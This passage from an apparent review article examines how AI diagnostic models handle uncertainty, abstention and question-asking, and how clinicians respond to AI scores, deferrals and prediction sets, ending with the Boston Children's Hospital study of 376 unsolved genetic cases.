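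The models did worst on differential diagnosis, often failing more than 80% of the questions, and best on final diagnosis. In 2023, *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* tested ChatGPT on 36 cases from the same source and also found that it did worst on differential diagnosis.

The 80% failure rate makes the models' differential diagnoses look worse than they were. A question could have several right options, and an answer failed unless it included all of them and no wrong ones. If a model judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right about 20% of the time. On a second measure, which seems to give partial credit, accuracy on the differential diagnosis was only about 8 percentage points lower than on the choice of tests. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, which may have lowered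 the scores.

Rao and colleagues conclude that language models settle on a single answer too early, while clinicians keep several possibilities open. The failure rate alone can't establish this, because listing one disease too many counts as a failure, just as listing only one does.

In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) compared 28 published cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, with 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease that attacks cartilage. Four Chinese models each gave three ranked diagnoses before seeing the test results and one final diagnosis afterwards.

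| Model | COPD, first-ranked diagnosis right | COPD, final diagnosis right | Polychondritis, first-ranked diagnosis right | Polychondritis, final diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 | 82% | 89% | 36% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 93% | 32% | 71% |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 89% | 82% | 7% | 29% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 89% | 93% | 11% | 25% |

The test results made little difference for COPD but more than doubled every model's accuracy for polychondritis. A clinic might not get the same benefit. DeepSeek's first three suggestions included polychondritis in only 12 of the 28 cases, but its final diagnosis was right in 20. In at least eight cases, therefore, results from tests ordered by the patient's own doctors led it to a disease it had not suggested. A clinic that ordered tests only for the model's three suggestions might never obtain those results.

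The models also made different kinds of errors on the two diseases. In the polychondritis cases, the most common error was to ignore negative evidence, such as a normal result that argues against a diagnosis. It accounted for 21 of the 61 errors in those cases, but none of the 12 in the COPD cases. Rarity may not be the only reason, because polychondritis affects several organs and COPD mainly affects the lungs. With only one rare and one common disease, the study can't separate the two explanations.

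### Training a model to recognise thin evidence

None of these experiments trained a model to notice that evidence was missing. Zhou and colleagues did so with ConfiDx, the group of four language models that they trained on hospital notes. They prepared the training data in four steps:

1. They collected official diagnostic criteria for 18 diseases of the heart, liver and hormone system.
2. Several language models working together marked the passages in each note that supported the diagnosis under those criteria.
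3. In half of the notes, the researchers masked some of the marked passages and labelled the note "uncertain". Medical experts checked that the masking hadn't changed the diagnosis.
4. They turned the notes into exercises with four tasks, which were to name the diagnosis, explain it, recognise whether the evidence was sufficient, and explain what was missing.

In one example, a note pointed to acute liver failure, but the criteria for that diagnosis require that the patient has no history of cirrhosis (scarring of the liver). The note didn't establish this, so the patient could have had a sudden worsening of existing cirrhosis, which needs different treatment. The trained model recognised and explained the uncertainty, while the untrained version gave a wrong diagnosis.

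| | Before training | After training | After training, on six new diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked notes recognised as uncertain | 6% at best | 59–66% | 47% on average |
| Missing evidence correctly explained | 2% on average | 21–25% | 14–19% |

Unlike the abstentions in MedAbstain, these warnings were clearly better than chance. Judging from the published scores, 70% to 77% of the notes that the trained models flagged as uncertain were masked, compared with 50% for random labelling. But the models were much worse at explaining what was missing than at recognising that something was. This is a serious weakness in practice, because a doctor needs to know which test to order.

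Larger models without this training did worse, even when they were given the right diagnosis and its criteria. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and three other models whether the evidence in 20 published case reports was sufficient. These models were 45% to 65% accurate, while the ConfiDx models reached 80% to 90% on published cases.

In another test, medical specialists used ConfiDx on 200 notes about the new diseases. They gave the model their own diagnoses before seeing its output. Seeing the output improved their recognition of uncertainty by 10.7% and their explanations of it by 26.3%, but made little difference to their diagnoses.

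This method would be hard to extend to the rarest diseases. Zhou and colleagues excluded diseases without clear diagnostic criteria, and a disorder known in three families is unlikely to have such criteria. The models may also have learned to spot traces of the masking, such as an abrupt change of subject, which would not help them with notes that were incomplete from the start.

### Asking and deferring

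A model that detects missing evidence can request more information or defer to a clinician. It makes sense to request information that is obtainable and could change the decision, and to defer when no available information would settle the case or when someone else is better placed to judge it.

The man with burning feet shows the difference. In the earlier invented figures, a wrong diagnosis costs €20,000 and a referral costs €2,000. His probability of Fabry disease is 45%, so answering "Fabry disease" now would cost €11,000 on average, while deferring would cost the €2,000 referral. Suppose the enzyme test costs €100 and would change the probability to either 98% or 2%.

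In the 45% of cases with a low enzyme level, the software would answer, at an expected cost of 0.02 × €20,000 = €400. In the other 55%, it would refer him for €2,000. Asking for the test would cost €100 + 0.45 × €400 + 0.55 × €2,000 = €1,380 on average.

Asking is the cheapest choice, although the man would probably still need a referral. A system that can only answer or abstain would refer him immediately.

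MediQ, an early benchmark for question-asking (Li et al., 2024), gave models part of a patient's information and let them request more. According to Yang and Wu's summary in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), its main result was that simply instructing models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse.

Dang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KnowGuard*, tried to improve the questions by giving the model an outside source of medical knowledge. They converted more than 300 World Health Organization guidelines into a network of over 100,000 links, such as one between a group of HIV drugs and inflammation of the pancreas. The model, GPT-4, starts with the patient's age, sex and main complaint. Each round then has three steps:

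1. The system retrieves links related to the patient's latest answer and to the links it already holds.
2. It scores each link by its similarity to the answer, GPT-4's rating of its relevance, and how often the conditions it connects have already come up. Links about the patient's own group, such as adolescents, get extra weight.
3. GPT-4 reads the highest-scoring links and either gives a diagnosis or asks another question.

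The main rival method has GPT-4 decide, yes or no, whether it has enough information to answer. The table compares the stronger versions of both methods, in which GPT-4 also explains its reasoning and combines several attempts.

| Source of the cases | KnowGuard's accuracy | Rounds | Self-judgment's accuracy | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriMedQA | 73.2% | 5.3 | 64.6% | 13.8 |
| MedQA | 74.1% | 5.4 | 72.9% | 13.0 |
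| CRAFT-MD | 72.0% | 6.5 | 70.0% | 12.2 |

The saving in rounds is large and consistent, but the gain in accuracy is less certain. Dang and colleagues seem to have chosen the scoring weights on the same cases they used for the comparison. Raising the weight of GPT-4's relevance rating from 0.6 to 0.7 cut accuracy on the MedQA cases to 71.6%, below the rival's 72.9%.

Dang and colleagues also report a substantial advantage on rare diseases, but only in a chart. Outside knowledge could plausibly help most where the model's knowledge is limited. However, World Health Organization guidelines probably contain little about ultra-rare diseases, so a clinic would need another source for those.

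### Three models choose between deciding, asking and deferring

In KnowGuard's tests, the model could answer or ask but not defer. Yang and Wu gave models all three options. They took 50 synthetic patients, covering 49 diseases, from the public dataset DDXPlus and showed each model 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each patient's recorded information, which made 200 case states.

The models chose from a fixed list of diseases and weren't told how much information was hidden. If a model chose to ask a question, it was then shown a list of the hidden questions and picked one. The researchers looked up the answer in the patient's record, and the model then had to choose a disease or defer.

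| Model | Decide | Ask | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states. A hospital that switched models could therefore see very different numbers of referrals for the same patients. Some of the disagreement may come from the settings, because the researchers turned reasoning off for GPT but left the other two at their defaults.

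Even after seeing all the information in the case, Qwen asked for more in half of the 50 cases, Gemini in 6%, and GPT in 2%. Asking wasn't necessarily a mistake, since a doctor with the same information might also want another test. The dataset doesn't specify when a model should ask, so the experiment can't show which model behaves best.

In the other 105 states where Qwen selected a question, Yang and Wu compared that question with one drawn at random from the same list.

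| After one answer | Qwen's own question | Random question |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 46 | 40 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 25 | 20 |
| Deferred | 34 | 45 |

Qwen made 11 more diagnoses after its own questions than after random ones, six right and five wrong. Even this increase is statistically inconclusive (p = 0.052). In 24 of the 105 states, the random question was the same as Qwen's. In the other 81, Qwen's question led to a better outcome than the random one 16 times and a worse outcome 16 times, counting a deferral as worse than a right diagnosis but better than a wrong one.

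Yang and Wu also ran Qwen on the same 200 states with only two options, deciding or abstaining. It made 105 right and 32 wrong diagnoses. With three options it made 78 right and 30 wrong ones, which is 27 fewer right diagnoses and two fewer errors. With the costs above, the two-option version would cost €766,000 in errors and referrals. The three-option version would cost €784,000 if every unanswerable question led to a referral, excluding the cost of answers to its questions.

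The three-option version looks safer on the 50 complete cases, where it made two wrong diagnoses instead of nine. But in 25 of those cases it gave no diagnosis, because it requested information that didn't exist.

### Does Microsoft's result conflict with this?

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, did much better at a task that involved asking for information. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which the system and generalist physicians asked questions and ordered tests in simulated consultations. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the physicians.

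The results are compatible because Yang and Wu measured how much one chosen question helped compared with a random one, while Microsoft measured accuracy at the end of a whole investigation. A system could score 83% by choosing tests well, interpreting the results well, or both. Separating these explanations would require giving MAI-DxO randomly chosen tests and measuring how far its accuracy fell.

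The number of questions probably matters too. One answer often can't settle a diagnosis, and a good first question may only show what to ask next. Qwen had to decide or defer after its single question, while MAI-DxO could follow up. The large improvement on polychondritis after test results also suggests that a full set of results can help far more than one answer.

The models differed as well. Yang and Wu compared questions from only one model, Qwen, which has 27 billion parameters, and none of their three models was among the strongest available in late 2026. Qwen's results therefore don't show that language models in general can't choose useful questions.

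The cases also favour MAI-DxO because published cases usually include the decisive test result and may have been in a model's training data. Synthetic patients avoid the training-data problem, but they may lack the odd details that help a doctor recognise a rare disease.

MAI-DxO's accuracy also doesn't measure how well it identifies cases in which it should defer. It was wrong in about one hard case in six, and a hospital would need to know whether its confidence was lower in those cases. A system that investigates well but never defers could still give a patient with a rare disease a confident wrong diagnosis.

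### What artificial gaps leave out

Researchers can hide a finding only if somebody recorded it. If no doctor asked the man with burning feet about sweating, his case contains no answer to hide, and a model would get no credit for generating the right question. This matters most for rare diseases, because the decisive finding is often something nobody thought to look for.

Artificial gaps also differ from those in hospital records, where a missing test can be informative because it may reflect what the doctor suspected. In Yang and Wu's experiment, the hidden answers were unrelated to any doctor's suspicions, so a model that learned to treat every blank as uninformative could do well there and poorly in a hospital.

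The answers in these experiments are also free, immediate and reliable. A real patient may not remember when the pain began, an enzyme result may take weeks, and a biopsy can cause harm. A model that asks as often as Qwen would cause far more expense, delay and risk in a clinic than in these experiments.

Most of the cases also involve diseases that the models have learned well. CLEAR removes the right answer from the list and MedAbstain removes a finding, but neither removes both. A patient with an ultra-rare disease may present both problems at once. Researchers could test this combination by taking solved cases of diseases absent from a model's training data, deleting the most informative findings, and letting the model answer, ask or defer.

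## Experiments with clinicians who see doubt, abstention or error

When software abstains, the outcome depends on what the clinician does next. Most studies of abstention calculate that outcome instead of observing it. Researchers separately collect the software's and doctors' answers to the same cases, then use the doctor's answer wherever the software would abstain. For example, Sun and colleagues tested learning to defer using readings that radiologists had already made.

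The calculation assumes that doctors who learn that the software has withheld its answer will decide exactly as if the software didn't exist.

### Testing the assumption on 259 clinicians

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. It used the records of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, a common condition that causes shortness of breath. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, COPD, any combination of them, or none. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the right diagnoses.

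Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The software gave each of the three diseases a score from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, the software withheld scores that were likely to be wrong and displayed the message "the model defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm that the message was not evidence for or against the disease.

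The results below cover only the 28 of the 135 scores that the software withheld from the second group. About three of those 28 were correct.

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores prevented nearly all the extra unnecessary treatment that the wrong scores caused, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw those scores.

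Suppose the software abstains on 200 decisions, half of which call for treatment. At these rates, clinicians would make 71 errors without AI, 96 with the scores shown and 83 with the scores withheld. Withholding the scores would therefore prevent 13 errors. A simulation would overestimate this benefit at 25 errors, because it would use the error rate without AI for decisions made after an abstention.

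Withholding the scores still looks better than showing them. In this example, withholding them causes one more missed treatment and 14 fewer unnecessary ones, so it would do more harm only if a missed treatment were over 14 times as serious as an unnecessary one. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a treatment may well be the worse error in respiratory failure, but 14 times worse is a large difference.

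The fall in accuracy from 62% to 50% and the rise in missed treatments are statistically significant. The gain from 50% to 55% is less certain, because the researchers compared each group with the cases without AI and not with the other group. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or haste later in the survey could explain part of the rise in missed treatments, which was about the same in both groups.

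### Why clinicians may have missed more treatments

Clinicians may have taken the deferral message as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed that the message didn't mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest availability bias as a possible explanation. This is the tendency to judge something as more likely when it comes to mind easily. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and no score for COPD, a doctor may think mainly about heart failure.

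Availability bias could matter less when software withholds all its output for a case. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a conservation task in which participants saw either all the AI output for a case or none of it, and deferral reduced the harm from wrong output. Software for rare diseases would often withhold only some of its output, as in the respiratory study, because it might score diabetes and amyloidosis but be unable to assess Fabry disease.

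Missed treatments increased more among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice. For these 181 clinicians, the share of missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% under abstention. For the 78 who had used one, it rose from 35% to 37%.

This doesn't establish that experience with AI solves the problem. The researchers didn't test the difference statistically, and the experienced group was older, more often male and more likely to be physicians. The survey question also covered any clinical decision support tool, with or without AI. Longer medical training did not seem to help. Missed treatments rose by 11 percentage points among physicians and 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

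The software in this experiment was unrealistically good at detecting its own errors, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. Software relying on a real confidence score would withhold more correct answers and show more wrong ones. The clinicians also worked from written cases in an online survey, where their mistakes could not harm patients.

### Wrong answers that stay on the screen

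Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Jabbour and several of the same colleagues had already measured its effect in a 2023 *JAMA* trial, in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the same three causes of respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

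About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Even with these explanations, accuracy fell by 9.1 points. The explanations recovered about 2 points (95% confidence interval: −2.7 to 7.2), so a modest benefit is possible.

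Explanations may add little even when the AI is helpful. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction.

Automation bias can be much stronger than in the *JAMA* trial. *Augmentation or erosion*, another 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to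 45.5%.

Experience also helped in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with 20 breast-imaging residents and 300 readings. The odds of agreeing with a wrong AI estimate were about a tenth as high for advanced residents as for beginners. Experience probably offers less protection with rare diseases, because doctors see few cases of each, while a radiologist may have read thousands of mammograms.

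Doctors can also trust software too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists who were wrong switched to the AI's right answer in only 10% of cases (139 of 1,384). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 86% of cases (487 of 569). These results may differ from Jabbour's partly because the dermatologists formed their own judgment before considering the AI's advice, whereas Jabbour's clinicians saw the scores before answering.

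*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 57 studies. Ten described over-reliance or related biases, while others reported that clinicians dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use the software.

### Physicians with evidence that the AI was wrong

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) let physicians see the results of their decisions, whereas clinicians in the experiments above had to judge the AI's answer from the case in front of them. In the first of two online experiments, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented rare disease called Lyndsay syndrome. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity.

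The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it.

After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The right rating is the difference between the two recovery rates.

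| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled as low sensitivity | Right rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

When the drug worked, following the labels meant that fewer patients would recover. On average, a physician left about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, which would mean six or seven fewer recoveries. In the other group, about three went untreated, which would mean one or two fewer recoveries.

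Following the labels also made the mistake harder to discover. A physician who treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients had only three untreated ones for comparison. The drug was useless, but a 70% recovery rate looks like success unless one sees that untreated patients recover just as often. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may face a similar problem, because that diagnosis gives little reason to order the tests that would reveal the true disease.

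The physicians did learn something from the outcomes. Their rating of the effective drug was almost exactly right for "low sensitivity" patients but wrong for the other group. Every group of physicians had labels, so the experiments can't show how well they would have judged the drug without them.

The task was also very artificial. The physicians knew nothing about each patient except the label, and the instructions didn't mention whether anyone had tested the AI. Vinas and colleagues suggest that participants probably assumed the system had already been validated.

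Vinas argues in *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) that an AI's errors may be even harder to detect in rare diseases, because the evidence is poorer. This is plausible, but the two experiments didn't test it, since neither included a common disease.

### Showing doubt as a percentage or in words

A useful display of uncertainty would make doctors trust the software less when it is wrong and more when it is right, but most experiments measure only part of this effect.

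Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed breast ultrasound images to 28 professionals, mostly radiologists. A model that was 81% accurate suggested whether each image showed healthy tissue, a benign tumour or a malignant one. In later rounds, participants also saw a percentage for each option. When the highest percentage was below 90%, they took longer than they had without percentages. Their trust in the suggestion was 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale, and their agreement with it was 0.19 points lower.

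Caution about low percentages is sensible, but the percentages may not have caused all the caution, because images with low percentages were probably harder and every participant went through the rounds in the same order.

Rezaeian and colleagues also report that percentages of 90% or more made participants less accurate, which they attribute to over-reliance. The published numbers are too inconsistent to support that conclusion. The paper reports that an accuracy drop of 8.7 percentage points with low percentages was not significant (p = 0.675), but that a drop of 1.5 points with high percentages was (p = 0.020).

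Both results can be right only if one estimate is about 30 times as precise as the other, but for trust and agreement the precision was nearly equal. A swap in the published table would explain the mismatch. If the two p-values were swapped, the study provides no evidence of over-reliance on high percentages, and if the two drops were swapped, over-reliance was much worse than the paper reports.

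Displaying uncertainty can also increase trust. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), nine physicians made 270 assessments of software that outlines infected areas on spinal scans. When they saw where the software was uncertain, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Knowing which parts are doubtful may make the rest more believable, but greater trust and speed help patients only if physicians still find the software's errors.

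Evidence on doubt expressed in words comes mostly from interviews. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), trainee general practitioners in Germany said that language models sounded certain and stated their limits only when challenged. Most trainees felt less uncertain after using one, mainly because it confirmed what they already thought. One trainee described "a false sense of security" when the model's output matched their own idea. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) complained that the software always provides an answer.

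Abstention might also change how people treat the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 online participants to make eight personal-finance decisions. An AI advised one group on every decision but showed the other group "No advice available" on two of decisions 3 to 6. The researchers then measured how often participants switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

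| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who rated their own expertise highly (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Other participants (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between confident and less confident participants was statistically significant, but the 5.3-point fall among the less confident was not. Wolczynski and colleagues think people who trust their own judgment find it tiring to keep weighing it against an AI's. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of abstention. When one group got no advice, the other got a recommendation for a particular good option, even if the participant had already chosen an equally good one. This could have irritated confident participants.

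If doctors respond the same way, a specialist might be more likely to accept advice from software that sometimes abstains, while a less confident doctor might be less likely to. But acceptance is only desirable when the advice is right. All the advice in this experiment was sound, so the results can't show whether abstention would also make people more likely to accept bad advice.

### When a prediction set helps a decision

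In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) use decision theory to compare probabilities with prediction sets, which list possible diagnoses without showing which are more likely. Calibrated probabilities are all a doctor needs if the doctor has no information that the software lacks and wants to minimize average loss.

Suppose the software returns the same set, "diabetes or Fabry disease", for two patients. Treating a patient for diabetes costs nothing extra if the patient has diabetes and €20,000 if the patient has Fabry disease. A referral costs €2,000 either way.

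| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Fabry disease | 40% | 8% |
| Average cost of treating for diabetes | €8,000 | €1,600 |
| Choice with the lowest average cost | Refer | Treat for diabetes |
| Choice with the best worst case in the set | Refer | Refer |

Doctors can treat the two patients differently only if they see the probabilities. The set is enough for a doctor who wants to avoid the worst outcomes. That doctor finds the highest cost each action could have across the diagnoses in the set, then chooses the action whose highest cost is lowest. Here the doctor would refer both patients, which for patient 2 costs an average of €400 more than necessary.

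Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, prove that this is the best rule for someone who knows only the sets and their coverage and wants a limit on loss that holds with a chosen probability. Whenever the set contains the true diagnosis, the loss can't exceed the worst case in the set. With 90% coverage, the limit holds for at least 90% of patients. They also show that the best sets for this purpose depend on the losses from each decision, so a single probability threshold for all diagnoses may not produce them.

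The rule provides no limit for the other 10% of patients, who could include everyone with a rare disease.

Sets also save doctors' attention, according to Hullman and colleagues. A doctor can't consider thousands of diseases in one appointment, but can check for the typical findings of five. A ranked list can also save attention, but one of fixed length doesn't get longer when the software is less certain.

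Doctors also often know something that isn't in the record, such as what the skin of the man with burning feet looks like. Even a perfectly calibrated probability can then be wrong for him. A set of possible diagnoses leaves the doctor to choose between them, but it gives no starting probability to adjust.

People can misread sets in several ways, some of which Hullman and colleagues model mathematically:

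- They may treat every diagnosis in the set as equally likely. With three diagnoses, this would raise the man's chance of amyloidosis from 15% to 33%.
- They may check only whether the set contains their own guess. A doctor who suspects diabetes would find it there and feel confirmed, although the set also contains two rivals.
- They may think that 90% coverage, which is only an average, applies to this particular patient's set.

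Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described using prediction sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous and to identify patients who should stay in hospital. Ruling out a disease because the set omits it would be especially risky for rare diseases, which standard sets are most likely to omit.

The cited experiments had people label images, and one found that participants were more accurate when they had to choose a label from the prediction set. It is uncertain whether this would hold for doctors. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (2026) compared prediction sets with the labels that several experts had given to the same images of cervical cells. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones. A doctor who notices implausible diagnoses in a set may start to ignore the plausible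 ones.

### How much of this applies to rare diseases

Most of this evidence comes from common conditions such as pneumonia, heart failure and breast tumours, and the rare disease in Vinas and colleagues' experiments was invented. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* reports a trial in which 22 physicians in Japan diagnosed 16 written cases in January 2021, half of them with an AI's top-ten list. The list lacked the right diagnosis in eight cases, as it would for a patient whose rare disease is not in the database. But the trial used common illnesses, including asthma, pneumonia and type 2 diabetes, which physicians could easily think of without help.

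Chen and colleagues' test of RareLens did involve real rare diseases. The software flagged 78.4% of the rare cases, but physicians who had seen its output flagged only 56.9%, so they must have rejected a correct alert in at least one rare case in five. This looks more like the dermatologists' distrust than like automation bias. However, the test compared physicians with and without the output and did not compare different ways of displaying its uncertainty.

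Jabbour's result may matter most for patients with sparse records, because software will probably abstain most often for these patients, as Jiang and colleagues' phenotype ranker did. If doctors took an abstention to mean that a rare disease was unlikely, they might not order the tests that would supply the missing data.

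## Observations from clinics and published case reports

In the tests and experiments so far, somebody nearly always knew the right diagnosis before the software ran, but in a clinic often nobody does. Researchers there can count the diagnoses that doctors later confirm, but an unconfirmed suggestion may be either wrong or untested. Patients the software doesn't flag usually get no further check.

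### 376 unsolved cases in Boston

In June 2026, researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI published a study in *NEJM AI* of 376 cases that specialists had already analysed without finding a genetic cause. They gave each case to o3 Deep Research, an OpenAI reasoning model that searches the scientific literature. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes the procedure:

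1. The team prepared an anonymous packet for each patient. It contained HPO terms, age and gender, sometimes a doctor's notes, and a table of DNA variants. Most packets included data from both parents.
2. For each variant, the table gave its rarity, its predicted effect on the protein, its classification in the public database ClinVar, and the quality of the reading in each family member.
3. The model proposed the most plausible genetic explanation and set out the evidence for it.
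4. At least two team members reviewed each candidate, using the criteria that clinical laboratories use to classify variants, and settled disagreements by consensus.
5. A candidate counted as a diagnosis only after experts had classified the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a certified laboratory had confirmed it, and the clinical team had told the family.

This process led to 18 diagnoses.

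| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% |
| All | 376 | 18 | 4.8% |

The overall yield depends heavily on the mix of cases. More than half of the cases were sudden deaths, and without them the yield is 16 of 176, or 9.1%. The 13.3% yield for early psychosis is based on 15 cases, so the true yield could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

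One of the neuromuscular diagnoses was for a woman whose muscle weakness began when she was nine. She learned its cause about a week before her 28th birthday. She has a form of myofibrillar myopathy, a disease with only 60 patients described in published reports, according to ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026).

In one of the psychosis cases, the variant table didn't list the cause. The model linked a run of low-quality readings on chromosome 22 to the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems, and proposed that a piece of the chromosome was missing. New sequencing confirmed the deletion, which causes DiGeorge syndrome. The poor readings were a clue, just as a missing blood test in a hospital record can be.

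OpenAI counts seven of the 18 diagnoses as "rediscoveries", meaning that someone outside the research team had already made them, but the record the team reviewed didn't include them. These seven are still a fair test of the model because it reached the diagnoses without being given them. Only the other 11 diagnoses (2.9% of the cases) were new.

Researchers can get a similar yield without a language model. *Solving patients with rare diseases through programmatic reanalysis of genome-phenome data* describes an automated search of 4,411 undiagnosed cases for rare variants already known to cause disease. The search had solved 120 cases (2.7%), and others were still under investigation. The Boston cases may have been harder, since many had already been analyzed several times. But in several of the Boston diagnoses, public databases already listed the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic,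 so a simple search might have found some of these too. The Boston study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of its 18 diagnoses needed the model.

In OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026), co-author Suyash Shringarpure says the team spent a lot of effort preparing the data and had curated the lists of symptoms, so the study also didn't test sparse records.

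### The model's confidence scores

Before trying the unsolved cases, the team ran the model twice on several sets of solved ones. It named the right gene and variant both times in 48 of 51 cases of various rare conditions, and gave the right diagnosis both times in 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases. These figures are probably optimistic, because the team used solved cases to improve its instructions to the model. Shringarpure says accuracy rose to 80–90% as the team added warnings about particular mistakes.

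The recorded diagnoses weren't perfect either. In one trial on 20 solved cases, the model got 19 right. When the researchers reviewed the remaining case, they found that the patient had two genetic causes, and the model had identified both, but they had recorded only one.

The model also produced a confidence score for each answer. The mean was 85.6 for cases it got right both times and 42.1 for cases where its answer was wrong or unknown. Each case's score seems to be the lower of its two runs. The reviewers used the scores to focus on the most promising candidates. This is sensible because a difference of more than 40 points suggests the scores separate right from wrong answers fairly well, although two averages don't show how much the scores overlap.

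OpenAI acknowledges that the scores are not calibrated probabilities. Scores calibrated on solved cases would still have been far too high for unsolved ones, where fewer answers are right. Suppose that 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong answers score at least 80. In 100 solved cases with 80 right answers, 64 right and 2 wrong answers would reach that score, so 97% of the high-scoring answers would be right. In 400 unsolved cases with 20 right answers, which is close to the Boston yield, 16 right and 38 wrong answers would reach it, so only 30% would be right.

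The reviewers could also see the scores while judging the candidates. If they examined the high-scoring ones more carefully, they may have dismissed some correct candidates that had low scores, which would make the scores seem more reliable than they are.

### How many wrong suggestions the experts checked

The researchers didn't measure the time saved, the clinicians' effort or the work that false positives caused. If the model made one suggestion per case, the reviewers would have checked 376 suggestions for 18 diagnoses, or about 21 per diagnosis. Alan Beggs, who directs the hospital's Manton Center for rare-disease research, says in OpenAI's event recording that the model usually nominates two to six candidates, and that possibly none of them is right. That would mean about 42 to 125 candidates per diagnosis.

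Catherine Brownstein, another co-author, describes working on a candidate variant for several hours before realising that it can't be the cause. ABC News reports that the model helped specialists sift through each case in about six to ten minutes, but that figure probably leaves out most of the checking. Still, checking a handful of candidates is much less work than checking the several thousand variants that remain after an analyst has filtered out the common ones.

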